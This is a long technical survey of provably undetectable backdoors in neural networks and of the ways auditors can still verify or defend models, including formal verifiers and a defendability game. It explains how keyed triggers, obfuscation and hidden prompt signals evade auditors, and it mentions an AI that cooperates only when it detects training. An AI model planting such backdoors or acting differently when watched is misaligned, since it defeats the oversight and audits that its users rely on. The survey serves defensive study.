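Hardness assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, calls the result an important step towards settling the open question of whether P equals NP. The refutation removes the basis for Froese and colleagues' conclusion that listing a network's linear regions is close to the best possible way to audit it. The NP-completeness results still hold, and the backdoor theorems do not assume the hypothesis.

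In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits the algebraic properties that make cryptographic systems using these lattices more efficient. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports that the algorithm's running time can grow roughly like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The attack would still need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest of the current US standard systems.

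The random-feature theorem is about arbitrary lattices, so it does not require problems on structured lattices to be hard. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for cryptography based on them.

The signature theorem relies on the weakest assumption of the three, because any one-way function will do. If one candidate failed, a supplier could switch to another. No one-way functions would exist if P equalled NP, but a proof that P and NP differ would not show that they do exist, because it would establish hardness only in the worst case.

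All three results are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as n grows. A bank cannot use them to work out how long it would take to audit a network of a given size.

### What follows for certifying robustness

Suppose a training procedure always produces robust classifiers, so that no small change to a valid input flips the answer. If that procedure has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce classifiers that have an adversarial example near every input but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the robust ones. An efficient test that certifies 90 per cent of the honest classifiers must then wrongly certify almost 90 per cent of the backdoored ones. An efficient test that is sound, meaning that it certifies only robust classifiers, can therefore certify almost none of the honest ones.

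Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. That is a fair description for auditors who can only query the model. The signature theorem applies to every training procedure, so if the certified distance allows input changes large enough to hold a signature, no efficient query-only test can be sound and also pass a useful share of robust models.

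For white-box auditors, the conclusion holds only if the robust training procedure has a backdoor that someone reading the weights cannot detect. Some procedures cannot have one, such as those for which an efficient and sound white-box test certifies most of the networks they honestly produce. The test would not certify any network with a trigger inside the certified distance, so it would detect the backdoor. Methods such as interval bound propagation, which Agarwal used to certify part of a small network's input space, can therefore protect the networks and distances for which they succeed.

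Random Fourier features are also a poor example of a robust procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial attacks, and they argue that their backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. But Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder at producing adversarial examples for this construction.

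If an efficient search works on the backdoored networks, it must work about as often on honestly trained ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Honestly trained random-feature networks must therefore have the same weakness. The planted direction remains undetectable, but it lets its owner do nothing that an outsider couldn't do by running the search.

### How this differs from Cohen's theorem

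Both Cohen's theorem and the cryptographic ones describe detectors that fail, but they differ on almost every other point.

| | Cohen's theorem | Theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved assumptions | none | one-way functions, hard lattice problems or planted clique |
| Kind of failure | every detector is wrong about at least one program | every detector does hardly better than guessing on average |
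| What the detector must handle | all programs | models from one honest and one dishonest procedure |
| Detectors covered | all algorithms, however slow | polynomial-time algorithms |
| Question | will this program infect others? | did Train or Plant produce this model? |
| What the attacker uses | a copy of the detector | a secret key, with no knowledge of the detector |

Cohen's theorem allows for detectors that are right about nearly every program in actual use, so it does not imply that anyone can hide a backdoor. If P equalled NP, Cohen's theorem would still hold, but an efficient white-box auditor could find both the signed inputs and the hidden directions that the undetectable-backdoor theorems rely on.

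The cryptographic theorems do not imply undecidability either. They apply to networks with a fixed input size, so exhaustive search still works if the inputs are digital. For each form the bank might receive, the auditor would check whether any form within the allowed distance gets a different decision. This search always determines whether a trigger exists, and hardness assumptions limit only how quickly someone can find it. No such search works for viruses, because a program that has infected nothing after a trillion steps may still infect something on the next one.

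Someone who has the key can demonstrate the trigger without searching for it, by running the network on one input and its doctored version. How strong a computational guarantee is in practice therefore depends on the key staying secret as well as on the mathematics.

With random Fourier features, an unlimited search can usually also tell whether someone planted the trigger. If the hidden layer is wide enough, untampered weights almost never have a direction along which every node gives a value close to a half-integer, so finding one is strong evidence of tampering. An unlimited search cannot tell whether someone planted the statistically undetectable backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues.

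## Do these theorems cover the models people use?

The theorems do cover language models when the auditor can only send queries, because a prompt has plenty of room for a signature. They limit auditors who can read the weights less, because Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorems cover networks with one random hidden layer, which few people deploy. Later papers extend these white-box theorems to deeper networks, but none covers a large language model that a company trains and releases in the usual way.

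### Obfuscated networks

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Cryptographers have a precise version of this idea for circuits, called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated with iO, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which one it was.

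*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to extend the white-box result to feedforward networks trained by any procedure. In its construction, an honest supplier trains a network, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient auditor can tell the two networks apart, even with access to all the weights.

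The guarantee of iO doesn't apply directly, because the clean and backdoored circuits give different outputs on triggered inputs. The proof gets around this with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. In outline, the argument is:

1. The backdoored circuit contains one 256-bit output of the generator, and the backdoor opens only for someone who supplies a 128-bit string that produces it.
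2. Swap that output for a truly random 256-bit string. No efficient auditor can notice the swap.
3. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly nothing opens the backdoor any more. The circuit now computes the same function as the clean one, and iO hides the remaining difference.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain that a satisfiability formula could not take the generator's place, because nobody knows whether satisfiability is hard on average.

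The backdoor also requires a valid signature, so people who see doctored inputs cannot make new ones. The construction is therefore both non-replicable and undetectable to white-box auditors, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues had left open. But they had asked for a natural training procedure, and this one is hardly natural, because the theorem requires clean models to be obfuscated too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have honest reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. Still, a bank could refuse obfuscated networks, and the theorem would not apply if the supplier had to hand over the network exactly as training produced it. The result is also purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical because iO is so inefficient.

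### A frozen random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues do without obfuscation. Their theorem covers networks with many layers, under three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a table of random numbers from a normal distribution, producing m values, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this table.
- The later layers are together bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
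- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

Random compression of this kind is a standard technique because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The bi-Lipschitz condition excludes more of the networks in common use. Ordinary ReLU violates it by sending every negative number to zero, so the theorem uses "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. A later layer with fewer outputs than inputs also violates it, and a classifier with ten categories normally ends in such a layer. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore trained their test network to output an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image.

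A clean model here has a truly random first layer. The dishonest trainer changes only how that layer is drawn and otherwise trains honestly. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored finished networks is then at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With a million inputs (n) and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.01, which the logarithmic factor raises to about 0.03. The theorem also leaves a constant multiplier unspecified. If that constant were 1, no detector could flag backdoored networks more than about three percentage points more often than clean ones, however long it ran.

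The bound is nearly the best possible, because an auditor can achieve an advantage of order √(m/n) by adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In the example, this sum averages 100 million for a clean layer, with a standard deviation of about 14,000, and about 100 less for a backdoored layer. That difference gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.3 percentage points on one model. If a supplier backdoored every model independently, the auditor would need about 20,000 models for the combined shift to reach one standard deviation.

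In the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, a small change to the input flips the answer. This backdoor instead keeps the output almost the same after a change that should move it a long way. The key is a list of +1s and −1s that its holder can add to any input. If the input has a million numbers, adding the key moves it a distance of 1,000, but the output barely changes. Someone with such a key to the bank's model could change every field by one on a form that deserves approval and keep almost the same score, even if the changes should matter. The key does not let its holder choose the output, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger control is possible.

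The paper also defines the strength of a backdoor as the smallest gap between outputs that an outsider can efficiently achieve, divided by the gap that the key holder achieves. A key is useful only if this ratio is above 1. In the paper's theorem, the ratio grows roughly like 2^(n/m), assuming that lattice problems are hard. The ratio for the 2022 lattice-based backdoor is below 1.

The experiments are less informative than the theorem. The test network took 784-pixel images of clothing and had m = 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the bound gives almost no protection at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual distance for such a network to future work. They also tested single layers with 100 inputs. With m = 10, the planted key produced a gap of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the smallest gap found by any of three search methods was 0.03. But a key that strong leaves statistical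 traces. They think it plausible that no efficient detector could find them, but they have not proved it.

### Pretrained image classifiers

Both proofs work because the honest supplier's procedure begins or ends with randomness that cryptographers understand. Ordinary pretrained models have no such step, and nobody can write down the distribution of their weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by creating their own distribution.

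The construction starts with a trained image classifier and alters only its last, fully connected layers, in which every node receives values from every node in the layer before. The clean reference contains the original weights plus random noise, and the backdoored version also contains a faint hidden pattern. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem behind the ReLU result of Goldwasser and colleagues. The theorem shows that an efficient detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers grow, but it doesn't give a rate.

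Choudhary and colleagues count the reference as clean because it behaves like the original. The noise is too small to change an answer the original gives with a clear margin, and in their tests the two models agreed on 97.17 to 99.97 per cent of images. A detector that flags the reference therefore raises a false alarm, but one that passes it must also pass nearly all the backdoored models.

This argument applies to a detector that must correctly classify noisy models. An auditor can avoid it by refusing any model that shows signs of added noise, which would exclude few honest models if honest suppliers don't add any. The theorem doesn't rule out an efficient test for the noise. If the supplier started from a public model, the auditor could subtract the public weights and see that the model had been changed, but not whether the change was harmless. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*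 (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that the reference distribution of weights doesn't occur naturally.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors, which search for a possible trigger and flag the model if they find a suspicious one. They used three architectures and three datasets, with ten backdoored and ten reference models for each of the nine combinations. The mean advantage was 0.12, and the highest for any combination was 0.50. These figures count every difference as an advantage, even where a detector flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. Adding up the results gives a clearer picture:

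| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Clean models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than chance, and UNICORN may have had a slight edge.

Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test, and it would probably have beaten all three on some of these models. On photographs of house numbers, the reference versions of one architecture, ResNet-18, averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy and the backdoored versions 85.2 per cent, so an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have flagged most of the backdoored ones. The gap was much smaller for Vision Transformers, at most 1.4 percentage points. These results don't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit, but they do mean that its conclusion can't be assumed to hold for the particular models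 in the experiment.

Triggered images got the attacker's chosen label at least 93 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects, but only 61 to 75 per cent on traffic signs.

Eggen and colleagues use a different method for trained image classifiers, strengthening a direction that training has already produced. They conjecture, but do not prove, that auditors cannot detect the change.

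### Whether the assumptions still hold

The new attacks on lattice cryptography do not undermine these theorems. The random-feature theorem and the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues both rely on unstructured lattices, and the panel that assessed Anthropic's November 2026 algorithm reported no improved quantum attack on those.

Doubts about structured lattices predate the November results. In June, a post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would now recommend ideal lattices, a structured kind, as a foundation for security. The post criticized a set of proofs for "ring-LWE", a more efficient variant of LWE that the backdoor theorems do not use.

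Even a fast algorithm for every lattice problem would not expose the tampering that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, because the clean and backdoored distributions are provably close without any hardness assumption. The hardness of lattice problems is needed only to keep outsiders from finding pairs of inputs as good as the key holder's. If those problems became easy, the key would probably stop giving its holder an advantage.

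The security of a signature-based backdoor depends on the signature scheme the supplier picked. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cuts the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, while the larger versions remain impractical to attack. According to Anthropic, the attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general. A supplier planting a backdoor today could choose another scheme, but cannot change the scheme or key length in a model that customers already have. An auditor who keeps the weights can therefore try attacks that researchers discover years later.

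In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the 2022 lattice-based backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. They found no statistical difference between backdoored and clean models, but only for up to 128 inputs. They did not test the hardness assumption or whether the backdoor would survive further training.

### What is missing for large language models

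The three extensions differ most in what they accept as a clean model.

| | Kalavasis and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues | Choudhary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | any feedforward network, after obfuscation | deep networks with a frozen random first layer and bi-Lipschitz later layers | pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers |
| Clean model | honestly trained, then obfuscated | honestly trained on a truly random first layer | original weights plus random noise |
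| Assumption needed to hide the tampering | iO and one-way functions | none | sparse PCA is hard |
| Detectors covered | polynomial-time | all | polynomial-time |
| Limit on their advantage | shrinks faster than any fixed power | about √(m/n) | shrinks at an unknown rate |
| Experiments | none | small proof of concept | nine combinations of architecture and dataset |

An ordinary language model fits none of these descriptions. What a proof would still need depends on when the supplier tampers with the model.

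Training usually starts from random weights with a known distribution. A supplier could tamper before training by drawing the weights instead from a planted distribution that no efficient algorithm can tell from the honest one. The tampering would then be undetectable in the finished model too, by the same argument as for random Fourier features. It is harder to show that the backdoor would still work, because ordinary training changes all the weights, and none of these papers proves that a planted trigger would survive that. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the layer that contains the key.

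A supplier who tampers after training can check that the trigger works before delivering the model. But proving that the tampering is undetectable then requires comparing the altered weights with honestly trained ones, whose distribution nobody knows. Eggen and colleagues say that describing this distribution mathematically is an open problem, and they think a proof for trained networks would probably require it. Obfuscation and added noise both replace the unknown distribution with one that can be analyzed in a proof.

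Buyers may also train a model further, which can weaken a backdoor even if no one has found it. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers of their backdoored classifiers on a few hundred clean images. After 20 passes, the attack still succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time for two of the three architectures on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18 on images of house numbers, the attack's success rate fell from 80 to 3 per cent. They have no theorem that predicts which backdoors survive, and they did not test language models.

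Text poses a further difficulty because words have no last digits, which is where a key holder can hide a signal in the image and loan examples. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function, which hides a secret message in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. In their illustration, a correctly spelt word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. A random 128-bit secret would need 128 such words, about half of them misspelt, so a usable scheme would have to be much subtler. They leave open how to build one and how to define non-replicability for language models. Their theorem also requires the honest language model to be obfuscated.

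Eggen and colleagues describe related work by Draguns and colleagues, who put cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformer language models. No efficient auditor can trigger the hidden behaviour in such a model, even with white-box access. But the construction is not fully undetectable with white-box access, so an auditor may still be able to tell that the model has hidden behaviour.

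### Faults that nobody planted

All of these theorems are about tampering, but training also produces faults without it. Eggen and colleagues give some idea of how much difference tampering makes. A classifier has to represent its categories differently to tell them apart, so it contains directions that lead from one category to another. The researchers strengthened one such direction in each model and then optimised a trigger that pushes images along it. They also tested the triggered images on the original models.

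Across 16 tests on medical and everyday images, the triggers succeeded 93 per cent of the time on average in the altered models and 53 per cent in the untouched ones. The trigger made one Vision Transformer classify cars as trucks 91 per cent of the time before any tampering and 95 per cent afterwards. For another, which classified blood cells, the rate rose from 0 to 89 per cent. An auditor could correctly report that nobody had tampered with the original car model, and the customer's model would still be easy to fool.

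Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honestly trained networks in their class have faults that no efficient algorithm can find if lattice problems are hard. These faults are inputs that are far apart but have nearly equal outputs. They are unlikely to matter in practice. Customers sending ordinary inputs amount to an efficient algorithm, so they have almost no chance of hitting one by accident, and an attacker without a key cannot find one either. The danger comes from a trainer who chose the weights and the key together.

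Many faults that nobody planted are much easier to trigger. A loan model might learn from bad data to approve everyone in a certain postcode, and ordinary applicants would soon trigger the fault. The undetectability theorems don't imply that such a fault is hard to find, because nobody chose the weights to hide it. The NP-completeness results apply to the general search for bad inputs, but only in the worst case. If an attacker with no secret can find a fault efficiently, an auditor with the same access and computing power can find it by the same method. An auditor who can only send queries may miss faults that an attacker with stolen weights can find.

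## Which kinds of model can be audited with a guarantee?

The hardness results apply to broad classes of networks that include hard cases. If a supplier has to deliver a model from a narrower class, an auditor can sometimes prove within seconds that no input causes a given kind of misbehaviour, whatever the supplier intended. The restriction usually makes the model less accurate or less general, and the proof covers only properties that can be stated exactly.

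### Affine networks

An affine network has no activation functions, so each node passes on its weighted sum. The network's output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers it has. Wurm notes that every verification problem studied before his paper is in P for such networks. Finding the input with the highest score, for example, is a linear program if the conditions on the inputs are linear.

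An affine model can still contain a backdoor. Suppose the bank's score is y = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ and the bank approves any score of at least 1. This model makes the same eight decisions as the three-node loan network, including the wrong one on (0, 1, 1). But the auditor can see immediately that x₂ and x₃, which should make no difference, have non-zero weights. With 60 irrelevant fields, the highest score for an applicant without enough income is the constant plus all the positive weights on those fields. Computing it takes at most 60 additions instead of 2⁶⁰ trials.

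However, in an affine score, the effect of one field cannot depend on another. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no threshold approves exactly those forms on which two fields differ.

### Building the property into the model

Regulators of credit scoring and insurance pricing require some models to be monotone. In Wurm's example, a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Checking this for an arbitrary ReLU network is co-NP-complete, but a designer can avoid the check by using only non-negative weights. ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so a network built only from ReLU nodes and non-negative weights is monotone. An auditor can confirm the signs in one pass over the weights.

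The three-node loan network has no negative weights, so it is monotone, yet it has a backdoor. Monotonicity makes this kind of backdoor easy to find. In a monotone network with 60 irrelevant fields, the form with too little income and "yes" in every other field scores at least as high as any other form with too little income. If the bank's model refuses that form, it refuses all 2⁶⁰ such forms. The node that recognised a secret pattern needed a weight of −1 on each field that had to be "no", which the sign rule forbids.

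In its simplest form, the sign rule also excludes some monotone functions. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that the usual activation functions are convex, so these networks cannot fit non-convex functions. For example, they cannot learn a score that rises with income and then levels off, because their slope can never decrease. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) removes this limit by alternating activations that level off on the left, as ReLU does, with ones that level off on the right. It proves that such networks can approximate any monotone function with a fixed number of layers. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves a similar result for a design that combines maximum and minimum operations. The task itself must still be monotone, which makes sense for income but not for a cat detector,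 where nobody can say which way the score should move when one pixel gets brighter.

A limit on sensitivity suits images better. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. *LiST* (2026) gives the standard bound on L, the product of the layers' constants. In the three-node network, each layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. The form (0, 1, 0) scores 0 and approval requires a score of 1, so no change shorter than 0.5 can get it approved. The auditor gets this certificate from one run of the network and one division. The 0.5 bound is slightly conservative, since the shortest change that works is about 0.58 long. In deep networks the gap can be much larger, so designers often force every layer's constant to be 1.

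*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its models improved certified accuracy by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz models. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no change to the image up to a given size alters the answer.

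If an input has such a certificate, no backdoor can flip the model's answer on it with a change smaller than the certified distance, however good the supplier's cryptography. The certificate does not cover larger changes. For example, changing the last digit of the form (0, 1, 0) to 1 is a change of length 1, twice the certified distance, and it activates the trigger.

### Branch and bound

Auditors can also get exact answers for some ReLU networks that weren't designed to be verified. They can use a complete verifier, a program that always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. Most leading verifiers of this kind use branch and bound, which alternates between estimating the range of a network's output and splitting the problem into smaller cases.

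The network that encoded a satisfiability formula has two nodes h₁ = ReLU(0.5 − x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). The auditor wants to prove that their sum, y = h₁ + h₂, stays below 0.8 for every x from 0 to 1.

1. **Bound.** The sum inside each node lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so each node outputs at most 0.5. This gives y ≤ 1, which is not enough.
2. **Branch.** Split the inputs at x = 0.5, where h₁ switches between active and inactive.
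3. **Bound again.** If x ≤ 0.5, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. If x > 0.5, the roles are reversed and again y ≤ 0.5.

Both cases are below 0.8, which completes the proof. If a case had failed, the verifier would have split it further and looked for an actual input that breaks the rule.

A verifier can get by with fewer splits if its bounds are tighter. Step 1 bounded each node by a single number, which left out the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large. A technique called linear bound propagation uses straight lines instead. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ is never above 0.5 − 0.5x and h₂ is never above 0.5x. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 0.5 without any split.

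*Beta-CROWN* (2021) explains why the search is complete. A node is unstable if the sum inside it can be either positive or negative in the region under study, and only unstable nodes need splitting. Once the verifier has split all of them, only linear cases remain. There can be exponentially many cases, but most nodes may be stable if the region is small, such as one photograph with slight changes to its pixels.

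### What verifiers can solve

Researchers compare these tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent) within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

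| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| Small Vision Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
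| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while the α,β-CROWN team removed the easy problems from the transformer set it proposed. Each image problem also concerns a single picture, so 200 proofs provide no guarantee for a new picture. Proofs that cover every possible input exist mainly for small networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems in a control-system benchmark that covers the whole range of states, but those networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

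Three benchmarks are relevant to whether a supplier could deliberately make an audit fail. The first contains networks built from random satisfiability formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in the NP-hardness proofs, and four tools solved all 100 problems. The second contains networks rewritten to have more unstable nodes while computing the same function. The tool α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems, while Bright solved 68 per cent. The third, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and PyRAT, which came third in the competition, found seven.

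None of these tests uses cryptography. On a network with a signature backdoor, a verifier would almost certainly run out of time. The auditor can still be safe by accepting a model only when the verifier completes a proof. A supplier then gains nothing by making a network hard to verify, but honest suppliers have to deliver networks that verifiers can finish checking.

This policy also depends on the verifier having no bugs. Ladner and colleagues count wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than any other tool. Under the rules, such a verdict counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had already removed problems whose counterexamples were easy to find, so the score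 doesn't show whether ACT was right. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Restricting the class of models can also help a defender who waits for a suspicious input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when someone who has the whole model can tell whether a particular input is a trigger. This is easier than judging the model without a particular input to check, which Goldwasser and colleagues prove can be infeasible.

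They define the task as a game about a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender gets either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, and must tell which.

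The defender can read the function and see its answers on random inputs, and could win half the time by guessing. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The guarantee depends on the attacker choosing f before learning x*. Suppose the functions are those that answer 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that answers 1 only on x*, and an f* that answers 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on a single input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

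If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For rules of the form "approve if income is at least t", the VC dimension is 1. Changing t can produce either answer for a single income, but no t approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher.

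Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes, with a cap at the one-half that guessing gives. Their bounds imply that if the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in 100,000, a defender can win at least 98.5 per cent of the time. With the same VC dimension, if the backdoor can change one input in 100, some attacker can keep every defender from winning more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

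The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function and learns from them to predict what a normal function would output on the input in question. The sample is small enough that it probably misses every input the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's output. The strategy fails if ε is too large for the class, because the attacker can then change one output within a set of inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, and the resulting function looks as normal as the original.

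This general prediction method takes exponential time. A faster one exists if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to closely approximate any function in the class, with high probability and for any input distribution. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if triggers are rare enough.

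The converse is false, at least in a model where all programs can consult a shared random function. The counterexample is a class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but the class contains no f* close enough to f for the attacker to use, so the defender wins easily. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary one-way functions would give a similar example without the shared random function.

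Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input's fields until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to run the tree once and flag the input if its leaf is too deep. A leaf reached by testing k different fields receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs. A rare backdoor must therefore use a deep leaf, and ordinary inputs seldom reach deep leaves in a tree with few leaves. With 1,000 leaves and a 1 per cent chance of error, the rule in the proof flags any input whose path tests 17 or more fields. A trigger that fills in 60 fields would typically need a path of about 60 tests. The theorem doesn't cover real loan forms, because they are not uniformly random.

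The depth rule examines how the tree reaches its answer. A similar check on logical formulas, which looks for unusual activity at each gate, can fail. Christiano and colleagues give a backdoored formula whose output differs from the clean formula's on only one input, even though every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing on general circuits, even if the attacker changes a circuit's output on only one input. Feedforward networks can simulate circuits, so the same result applies to the class of all feedforward networks.

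The positive results also depend on the trigger being random, so the game does not cover a loan form with a forged field or a supplier's signature. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. Nobody picks the trigger at random in that case either. They consider defences based on learning unsatisfying there, because a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour.

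### What a guarantee costs and covers

Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy of image classifiers trained to be certifiable. On CIFAR-10, one network classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0 per cent against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. At the same setting, a wider network was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but its certified share fell to 60.3 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on 14 per cent of the wider network's images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. For changes of up to 8/255, a network similar to the first classified 57.2 per cent of images correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5 per cent. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95 per cent accuracy on these images, but without certificates.

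A guarantee on a small component may also cover little of the system around it. The safeNLP classifiers judge, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, but their input is 30 numbers that a much larger language model has computed from the sentence. A proof covers a box of such numbers around known rephrasings of one sentence. Nobody has proved that the next user's wording will fall inside a box. Even within the boxes, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties.

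A proof about one component is more useful if someone also proves that the component's property makes the whole system safe. *Vancomycert* (2026) attempts this for a drug-delivery system containing a neural network. It acknowledges that for some systems, no simple property of the network would be enough to make the whole system safe, and that a bug in the solver could invalidate the proof. The study did not evaluate how well the network performs, since its aim was to show that training could produce a network that meets the specification. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that formal guarantees usually need assumptions about the environment, and that probabilistic guarantees are hard to combine in systems that mix AI with ordinary software.

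### Can anyone write the specification?

Wurm argues for building models to be verifiable. He calls monotone architectures and training methods that repair violations the "reasonable" response to the hardness of checking. A competition benchmark of 50 monotonicity problems about ACAS Xu networks supports him. The tools found a violation in every problem, so training alone had not produced monotonicity.

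*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) presents a more doubtful view, arguing that it is often impractical, "if not impossible", to specify what a network should do, and that researchers have therefore concentrated on local robustness, which is easy to specify. Part of the problem was the competition's specification language, which allowed only linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of one network. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version that can also compare several networks and express nonlinear conditions. It still doesn't help an auditor who cannot precisely define the property to be checked, such as what counts as a cat.

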